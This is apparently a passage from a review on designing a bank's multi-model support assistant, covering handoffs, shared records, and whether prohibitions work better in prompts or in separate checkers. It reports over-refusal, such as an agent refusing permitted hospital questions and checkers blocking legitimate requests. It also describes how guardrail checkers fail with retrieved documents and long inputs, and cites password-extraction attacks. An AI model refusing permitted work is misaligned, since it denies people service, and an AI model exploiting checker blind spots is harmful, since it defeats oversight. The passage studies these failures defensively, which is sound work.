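The checked list prevented most of Qwen3-8B's violations by stopping the system, but it produced no more correct decisions than the labelled fields did. A strict form can also make results worse for a model that already passes requirements on reliably. The two stronger models did worse with the checked list because they sometimes wrote a requirement down incorrectly and the code then enforced the mistake. GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost 2026 model, broke no requirements in 12 tasks with labelled fields but broke one with the checked list.

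The bank can avoid much of this problem because its forty rules are the same for every customer. An employee can write the checked list once, and code can attach it to every handoff. Models would then fill in only case-specific details, such as the payment date or the customer's wish not to receive phone calls. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's system a correct list, none of its decisions broke a requirement, although it still reached no decision in 39.6% of tasks.

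*Facts Without Rules* supports the same division of labour. A correct list of who may see each detail reduced leaks to 0 in 48 cases, but a corrupted one allowed 44. Wang and colleagues took the correct list from the answer key, so 0 in 48 is the best possible result, not what a model would achieve by itself.

### A shared record

The models could also read the original material instead of each other's summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models and found that most of the loss over several handoffs came from summarising earlier summaries. Writing each summary from the original record removed most of that loss. In Fiducia-bench's chain, two summaries separated the customer from the model that made the decision.

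A support assistant often doesn't need to summarize a conversation before handing it off. If a router sends a mortgage question to a specialist model, ordinary code can pass on the whole conversation, which may be only 1,000 tokens long. Handoffs are riskier when models have done a lot of work, such as searching records or checking documents, and the results are too long to pass on in full.

*An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, in which six agents assess a small company's security, from collecting basic information to writing the final report. In an early version, each agent received only the previous agent's output, and the recommendation agent proposed measures the company couldn't carry out. The developers then gave every agent access to one shared record, and they believe this improved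 the output more than any other change. But they noticed the improvement while building the system and didn't run the versions on identical inputs, so other changes may have contributed.

A shared record can also bring back the long context that dividing the work was meant to avoid. On hardware with a context window of 4,096 tokens, none of 30 runs of the six-agent system finished, because the record outgrew the window by the third or fourth agent. *PatchBoard* (2026) suggests a compromise in which each agent sees only the relevant part of the record, and code checks every change before saving it. On simulated household tasks, this system solved more than systems with an unchecked record, and removing the limited views caused one of the largest drops in tasks solved. The test did not measure whether the agents followed rules.

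Agents may also fail to read the record at the right time. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), every agent that depended on a partner checked the shared store at the start, when it was still empty. With one version of the prompt, agents running on GPT-6 Astra checked again and found their partner's entry in all 50 trials. With one clause removed, they did so in only one trial. Even with the clause, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 found the entry in only two of 50 trials. The bank should therefore have code insert the current record into each model's context, rather than expect the models to look for it.

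The record must also be correct. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four ways such records fail: they reveal information to the wrong agent, keep passing on outdated entries, retain contradictions, or lose track of where an entry came from. Later models can't be relied on to notice these faults. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen and colleagues introduced errors into the early steps of a calculation that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to complete. The model recovered from hidden errors 67% of the time when it also received the correct earlier value, but only 8% of the time when it had to spot the error unaided. The same model performed every stage of this test, but a system with several models would face the same difficulty if each trusted what it received. If the record keeps the customer's own messages beside the models' conclusions, later models can check those conclusions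 against the messages.

### The same rules in every prompt

Code can copy the bank's twelve prohibitions word for word into each model's system prompt, so that no handoff can drop or soften them. This makes every specialist's prompt longer. *Signed but Not Safe* cites a related result from MasDrift, another 2026 test, in which agents took fewer unauthorised actions when each call referred back to the user's original request.

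But copying a rule into a model's prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, found that small models were worse at keeping to their roles when a message from a user or another agent contradicted their system prompt. If the coordinator writes "tell the customer her refund is approved", the model drafting the reply has to choose between that instruction and its own rule against promising refunds. Each prompt should therefore state that messages from other models can't override the bank's rules, though small models may not follow that instruction either.

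Copying the rules to every model does not preserve the facts that trigger them. In Fiducia-bench, each model had the full policy and the facts still disappeared. A bank that splits its assistant across several models therefore needs code to distribute the rules and a reliable way to pass on the facts. A permission check before the last model acts can reduce the harm from lost facts. In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, such a check cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but it did not change the handoffs, so any other model that later read them without the check could still go wrong.

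### A test with one model and its own summary

A good test would separate the effect of a handoff from the effect of using several models. In one group of runs, a single model with forty rules would handle the whole conversation. In a second, the same model would stop halfway, write a summary, and continue in a fresh context with only that summary and the same rules. If compliance fell, the handoff would have caused the drop, because the model and its rules hadn't changed. In a third group, a specialist with ten rules would continue from the same summary. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the shorter prompt helps.

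The researchers could then repeat the third group with each remedy: fixed fields, the full conversation, or a shared record. They should use a current model that already handles most of the cases alone, since Fiducia-bench's low success rate made its final decisions almost useless for comparison. They would also need some cases where losing a fact leads to too much caution and others where it leads to too little. They would need about 690 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of clean replies from 90% to 85%.

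## Whether prohibitions work better in the main prompt or in a separate checker

Twelve of the bank's forty rules are prohibitions, and copying them into every specialist's prompt takes up much of the space that dividing the work was meant to save. The bank could instead give them to a checker, which reads the customer's message or the draft reply and looks only for violations. A checker makes mistakes too, so the bank needs to know how often each arrangement fails and whether both fail on the same requests.

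### Forbidding the obvious answer

A prohibition is most likely to fail when the forbidden answer is the one the model would naturally give. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The test has 2,500 questions, each with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and an instruction not to use that word. Rana first measured $P_0$, the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it. The model then answered each question 16 times with the prohibition, for a total of 40,000 answers.

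| Probability of the word without the prohibition | Questions | Answers that broke the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| under 20% | 1,004 | 5% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 22% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44% |

A logistic curve describes the trend:

$$\text{violation rate} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}.$$

The predicted rate at which the model uses a forbidden word rises from 5%, when it would never use the word without the prohibition, to 45%, when it always would. These predictions match the averages well, but individual questions vary widely. The prohibition still helps with the most obvious answers, which the model would otherwise give more than 80% of the time.

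Rana also looked for the point inside the model where the prohibition fails. Qwen2.5-7B processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and Rana estimated how likely the forbidden word would be if the model stopped after each one. The probability stays near zero until layer 21 and rises in layers 22 to 27. For the most obvious answers, it ends at 22% when the model obeys the prohibition and at 86% when it doesn't. Without the prohibition, it ends at 93% or 94% in both groups.

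Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In the last layers, the feed-forward steps make the forbidden word more likely, and attention makes it slightly less likely. When the model breaks the prohibition, the feed-forward effect is stronger and the attention effect is weaker than when it complies.

To test whether these layers matter, Rana replaced the model's internal state at one layer with its state from a run without the prohibition. Replacing a late state made the forbidden word more likely in cases where the model had avoided it, while replacing an early one had no effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because replacing the state after the last layer must reproduce the answer from the run without the prohibition, and after an early replacement, later layers can still use information about the prohibition from other positions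 in the text. The experiment shows at what stage the prohibition affects the answer, but doesn't explain why it sometimes fails to.

For such short prompts, the measurements don't support the dilution explanation of instruction loss, which would suggest that the model disobeys because it overlooks the prohibition. The words "Do not" received the same share of attention whether the model obeyed or not, and the forbidden word inside the instruction received almost the same share.

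Naming a forbidden word can also make it more likely to appear than if there were no prohibition. This happened in 27% of the failures, but also in 13% of the successes. Rana therefore suggests describing a category instead of naming the word, but hasn't tested whether this helps. The bank's rule against naming a competing bank already describes a category, and adding a list of rivals to the prompt might make the rule less effective.

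Rana's test is harder than a bank's setting because the forbidden word is the right answer and a one-word reply leaves no room to phrase it differently. A bank's assistant with 150 words can explain the refund process without promising a refund. Rana also tested only one model, and a larger one may behave differently.

### Rules against a model's habits

A similar pattern appears in longer outputs. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each. Tang marked two rules in each task in advance as contrary to how models usually write such code, for example because they ban a popular tool. A program checked the code from 247 runs. Models followed the marked rules 90.5% of the time and the other rules 99.8% of the time.

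The results behind the 90.5% average were very uneven. Models broke two rules about how to style a web page in 36 of 42 runs, which accounted for most of the 47 failures. They broke the other rules that went against their habits only about 2% of the time. In another experiment with eight such rules outside web styling, Claude Opus obeyed seven in every run and broke the eighth in all nine runs. That rule banned a whole software library for handling web addresses. The model avoided the library when it fetched pages but still used one of the library's small helper functions.

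Tang expected the wording to matter and wrote the rules in three ways, from full sentences to short tags. Compliance with rules that went against the model's habits did not detectably differ, at 90.5%, 89.5% and 91.5%. Rewording a rule in the style of a different template is therefore unlikely to help if the model is strongly inclined to break it.

### Prohibitions under load

These results seem to contradict Mittal's finding that a model obeyed bans on particular words almost as well when it also had to solve arithmetic problems in the same reply. Kutomanov's review concludes more generally that models still follow prohibitions well when they have another task to do at the same time.

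Both findings can be right, because a model can satisfy a prohibition by doing nothing. Suppose an assistant would use a banned word in 2% of its replies without the ban, and extra work makes it fail to apply each of its rules half the time. Violations of the ban then rise by at most one percentage point, but about half the replies will lack a required closing phrase. The ban looks more robust even though the model fails to apply both rules equally often. Mittal varied how much other work the model had, while Rana varied how strongly it tended to use the forbidden word.

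Vasileva's results fit this explanation. Models followed a ban on a certain letter so reliably as other rules were added that she calls the ban immune. But when the same kind of ban contradicted a list of required words, the models included the words in 73% to 100% of replies and broke the ban. Adding two to six compatible rules did not change this preference. So a prohibition that models follow alongside many other rules can still fail when another instruction requires what it forbids.

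The bank can estimate the risk of each prohibition by removing it from a test copy of the prompt and counting how often the assistant does the forbidden thing. If the assistant never asks for a PIN in several hundred conversations, it has little tendency to break that rule. If it promises refunds to a third of upset customers, the rule against promising refunds needs the most testing and perhaps a second safeguard. The test messages should include direct requests for what the rule forbids, since ordinary questions may never lead the assistant to do it.

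### Access rules for hospital records

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest evidence for a separate checker. The paper uses an agent that answers questions about intensive-care patients by writing code to search ten databases. Doctors, nurses and administrators are each allowed to see different parts of the records, and administrators, for example, cannot see diagnoses. The test has 154 questions that the agent may answer and 162 that it should refuse.

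The researchers compared three ways of enforcing the access rules. In the first, the agent's own system prompt contained the rules and an instruction to refuse when necessary. In the second, a separate model read the rules, the question and the agent's work, then decided whether to release the answer. In the third, GuardAgent, a separate model translated the rules into a short program that made the decision. The counts below are for GPT-4 and were calculated from the published percentages.

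| Where the rules were | Forbidden questions refused (of 162) | Permitted questions refused (of 154) | Permitted questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's own prompt | 147 | 45 | 5 |
| a separate model | 162 | 8 | at most 146 |
| GuardAgent | 158 | 0 | 154 |

Adding the rules to the agent's prompt made the agent nearly useless. It refused 45 permitted questions and answered 104 others wrongly, so most of the damage came from wrong answers rather than refusals. The separate checkers avoided this because they never changed the agent's prompt.

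The difference is probably unusually large. The researchers selected questions that the agent answered correctly with its original prompt and GPT-4, so changing that prompt could only lower its score. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the same approach left 59.7% of permitted questions correctly answered, compared with 3.2% with GPT-4, so the prompt may have suited GPT-4 badly. The separate checkers also had a worked example to follow.

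Xiang and colleagues report that the plain checker preserved 100% of the correct answers, but its precision figure implies that it refused eight permitted questions. The table therefore gives 146 as the maximum. GuardAgent was slightly better overall, but not on every measure. It refused no permitted questions but missed four forbidden ones. In one case, the plain checker wrongly added the diagnosis database to the list of databases a nurse could see, apparently because she needed it to answer her question, a mistake that code comparing a request with a fixed list can't make.

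A second test used an agent that shops and books travel on websites under six rules, such as not renting a car to someone without a driving licence. With GPT-4, putting the rules in the agent's own prompt stopped 58 of 100 forbidden tasks, the plain checker stopped 65, and GuardAgent stopped 80. Both checkers stopped more forbidden tasks than the main prompt did, though GuardAgent still missed 20.

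The checker also needs the operator's rules. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise generally harmful text, caught only about 3% of the forbidden hospital questions. A question about a patient's diagnosis is not harmful in itself, and whether it is forbidden depends on who is asking. Likewise, a general safety filter is not designed to flag a bank's assistant for recommending a rival's savings account.

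### What restrictive prompts cost ordinary users

A prohibition can affect customers who never ask for anything forbidden. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Gandalf the Red*, using an assistant that must keep a password secret. They work for Lakera, which sells security software for language model applications. They sent 1,000 ordinary requests to three OpenAI models, giving the models either no instruction to protect the password, a short one, or a long and detailed one.

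The long instruction made replies considerably shorter and changed their content, even when the model didn't refuse. The short instruction had a smaller but measurable effect. A bank that counts only refusals would miss these changes. Shorter replies aren't necessarily worse, though, and the researchers measured length and similarity to the original reply, not user satisfaction.

A checker that only blocks or passes replies doesn't change the ones it passes, but it does stop some permitted requests. How many it stops depends heavily on who is asking. Pfister and colleagues also wrote 60 legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones, and most defences let through a very different share of these than of the ordinary requests. The bank should therefore include awkward but legitimate questions in its tests, such as a customer asking whether an earlier refund has arrived.

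The study also included checkers, but the researchers warn against using it to rank checkers against prompts, because they put more work into the long instruction than into the model that checked the replies. Most comparisons of this kind have the same problem, since a well-written prompt can easily beat a carelessly written checker, and vice versa.

### Mixed requests and missing facts

Customers often ask for something permitted and something forbidden in the same message. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a test from such requests in *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026). They created 30 imaginary companies, each with rules about what its chatbot may and may not provide, and wrote questions to which several rules apply. For each question, they specified what a good reply must include and leave out. Nine models handled 33.1% of these requests wrongly.

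Suppose a customer asks how to dispute a payment and which other bank has better fraud protection. The assistant should answer the first part and decline the second. A checker that blocks the whole message breaks the bank's rule about explaining disputes, so it can't replace the prohibition in the main prompt in this case. It would be better to have the checker read the draft reply and send it back with a note to remove the recommendation. The main model must still write an acceptable second draft, so it still receives the prohibition, but only when its first draft includes a recommendation.

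A model may also break a rule because it doesn't know the rule applies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents that lacked the facts they needed to apply an organisation's rules. With no rules in the prompt, 95.3% of risky cases ended in a violation. Adding general rules to the system prompt reduced this to 40.7%, but the rate varied between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 25% and GPT-5.4 nano at 85%.

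A checker that reads only the conversation lacks the same facts that the main model lacks. If a bank forbids its assistant to discuss frozen accounts and nothing in the conversation shows that this account is frozen, neither the main model nor the checker can detect a violation. A checker with access to the account records could. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* treats inspecting the visible text and verifying against the organisation's data as separate safeguards. The advantage of the second comes from the extra information, which the bank could give to its main model instead.

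### Off-topic questions at a university

A checker can also keep an assistant on topic. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about academic rules at the University of South Carolina. It may explain a deadline but must not recommend courses, speculate about whether a petition will succeed, or handle personal data.

The assistant can stop a request at three points. First, one component classifies the student's question and refuses forbidden kinds before the search begins. Next, another component searches the university's documents, and if none is similar enough to the question, the assistant refuses and refers the student to a human adviser. This catches off-topic questions without a list of banned subjects, because a question about football won't match any document on academic policy. Finally, a checker reads the draft answer and either corrects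 it or replaces it with a refusal.

In a test of 30 questions, the assistant refused 12 of 14 forbidden ones and answered 14 of 15 permitted ones. These counts exclude one off-topic question, which the assistant refused only because the search found nothing. With so few questions, the true rate of correct refusals could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The test didn't include a version with the prohibitions in a single prompt, so it can't show whether the separate components helped.

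The developers noticed that strict checks often made the assistant refuse legitimate questions that happened to contain a term associated with a forbidden subject, without offering the student an alternative. A bank that bans investment advice could have the same problem when a widow asks how to close her husband's investment account. In these cases, the university's assistant now searches for related permitted content and offers rephrased questions that the student can click, which adds about 150 milliseconds. The developers haven't yet tested this with students, so nobody knows how often the suggestions match what students want.

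Stricter evidence requirements also lead to more refusals. The assistant refused 5.0% of 60 questions with no citation requirement, 6.7% when it had to cite at least one document in each answer, and 10.0% when it needed three citations. Reviewers found unsupported claims in two of 20 answers without the requirement and in none of 20 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Checkers distracted by documents

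Many assistants add retrieved documents to the customer's message before they answer, and a checker may see those documents too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the added documents change a checker's judgement. Five checking models judged each of 6,795 harmful requests, first on its own and then with five passages from Wikipedia. The passages were harmless, so the correct judgement stayed the same.

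The checkers changed their judgement of the request in 10.9% of cases on average, with a range of 3% to 24%. They changed their judgement of a finished reply in 8.4% of cases. Of the changes on requests, 72% turned a right judgement into a wrong one. For replies, the researchers labelled 150 changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

The documents seem to make requests look safer. When the researchers tested the checkers on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, adding documents changed the verdict in about 14% of cases, but only a third of these changes were mistakes. With the documents, the checkers passed some requests that they had wrongly blocked before. A bank that measured only needless refusals might therefore conclude that adding documents had improved its checker.

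A single document was enough to cause most of the changes, and random passages also caused many of them. Simple remedies did little. Having gpt-oss-120b reason longer reduced its changes by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 points for replies. Telling the checkers to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five models, a larger share of the changes on requests were then for the worse.

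The bank can avoid part of the problem by choosing what the checker sees. A checker for customers' messages can usually judge them without any documents. A checker for replies may need documents, because the payment record determines whether "your refund will arrive on Friday" is a correct statement or an improper promise. The bank could give the checker only that record rather than everything the assistant retrieved.

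### Checkers and long inputs

Checkers also miss more violations when a short piece of harmful text is surrounded by a lot of harmless text. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, embedded labelled examples in Wikipedia text at lengths from 250 to 32,000 words and tested 15 checkers, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. The table gives the share of harmful examples the checkers detected.

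| Checker | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0.1% |
| average of all 15 | 73% | 61% | 44% | 23% |

The average had already fallen by 12 points at 1,000 words, about the length of an ordinary support conversation. The share of harmless examples judged correctly rose by 1.3 points on average between 250 and 32,000 words. A checker that fails this way therefore does not cause a wave of customer complaints, and the bank would notice only if it tested the checker with long conversations that contain known violations.

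The researchers filled the same space with copies of the harmful text to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Average detection fell from 85% to 68% with these copies, and from 76% to 25% when the surrounding text was harmless. Most of the loss therefore came from the harmful text making up a smaller share of the input. In the six models they examined more closely, attention to the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level.

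These researchers then directly increased the attention in a small set of attention heads, which raised detection by up to 6.4 points. Doing the same in random heads had no such effect. Removing all the surrounding text raised detection by about 22 points, from 47.8% to 70.2%. Attention seems to be part of the cause, though these heads can't account for most of the loss.

The practical remedy is to split a long input into pieces and check each one. Chen and colleagues found that this improved detection considerably. But false alarms add up over the pieces, as they do over several checkers. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag almost 10% of harmless ten-piece conversations. Splitting can also separate a sentence from the context that makes it a violation. The bank's replies are at most 150 words long, so it has the easier option of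 checking each one as the assistant writes it, with only the customer's latest messages and the relevant record.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose the bank gets 10,000 requests, of which 200 ask for something forbidden, and the prohibitions in the main prompt fail on 20 of these. The bank adds a checker that catches 90% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the main model's, it catches 18 of the 20 violations. It also blocks 98 of the 9,800 permitted requests, or about five for every violation it prevents.

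The calculation changes if both models tend to fail on the same requests. Let $a$ be the share of forbidden requests that the main model gets wrong, $b$ the share the checker misses and $\varphi$ the correlation between the two, where 0 means that the errors are independent. Then

$$\text{share that both miss} = ab + \varphi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are 0.1 here, so the number of violations left among 200 forbidden requests is $2 + 18\varphi$.

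| Correlation | Share of the main model's 20 failures caught | Violations left | Permitted requests blocked per violation prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 11 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 0% | 20 | no violations prevented |

The checker catches 90% of forbidden requests in every row, so the bank can't find out which row applies by testing the checker on its own. It has to test the checker on requests that the main model has already got wrong.

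The two models' failures are likely to be somewhat correlated, because a vague rule, a missing fact or a misleading message can cause both models to fail, especially if they are copies of the same one. Language models may also be too lenient when checking whether rules were followed. In some of Tang's tests, a final stage reviewed the code for broken rules. When Claude Opus did this review and disagreed with the checking program, it was too lenient in 29 cases and too strict in 11.

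Different kinds of safeguard may overlap less. Pfister and colleagues tested the same attempts to extract the password against a detailed prompt, a prompt with a model-based checker, and a prompt with a simple text search. Only 14.5% of the attempts failed against all three. The selection of attempts may partly explain this low figure, because the researchers used the last message from each session, which had often just succeeded against one of the safeguards. The result still suggests that a checker that works differently could help the bank more than a second copy of its main model.

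The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. The plain hospital checker refused eight of 154 permitted questions, a rate that would block about 510 requests here. GuardAgent refused none, but zero out of 154 is compatible with a true rate of almost 2%, or about 190 blocked requests.

Only 20 of the 10,000 drafts contain a violation. A checker that reads drafts instead of requests would flag 18 of them, along with about 100 good drafts, so roughly six out of seven flagged drafts would be fine. The bank can make these false alarms less disruptive by having the main model rewrite a flagged draft, so that the customer still gets an answer.

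In the same example, the bank risks more violations if it removes a prohibition from the main prompt and relies on the checker alone. Suppose the main model would then give a forbidden answer to 120 of the 200 requests. A checker that catches 90% of these would leave 12 violations instead of two, and it would have to catch more than 98% to get back to two. Removing a rule that the model would seldom break anyway adds much less risk.

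### Four versions of the same assistant

A fair comparison would test four versions of the assistant, using the same model and customer messages for each. The first would have no prohibitions, to measure how often the model breaks each rule without being told not to. The second would have the twelve prohibitions in the main prompt, the third only in a checker, and the fourth in both. The prohibitions should be worded identically wherever they appear, and the researchers should spend equal effort on improving the prompt and the checker before the test.

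The checker should run in two versions, one using the same model as the assistant and one using a different model. If both versions catch forbidden requests equally well in general, but the different model catches more of the assistant's failures, then its errors are less correlated with the assistant's.

The messages should include forbidden requests, permitted requests that resemble them, mixed requests and ordinary questions. Some messages should come at the start of a conversation and others after thirty turns. For each version, the researchers would count violations and needless refusals. They would also have the permitted answers judged by people who don't know which version wrote them. Finally, they should measure how well the assistant follows the other 28 rules, since supporters of short prompts expect moving the prohibitions out of the main prompt to improve this.

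About 435 forbidden requests per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 10% to 5%. Measuring the correlation between the main prompt's failures and the checker's requires more requests. If the main prompt fails on 10% of forbidden requests, researchers need 1,000 of them to collect 100 failures, and that would give the share the checker catches only to within about six percentage points. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point would require about 1,500 permitted requests. The hospital test had 154 permitted requests and the university test had 15.
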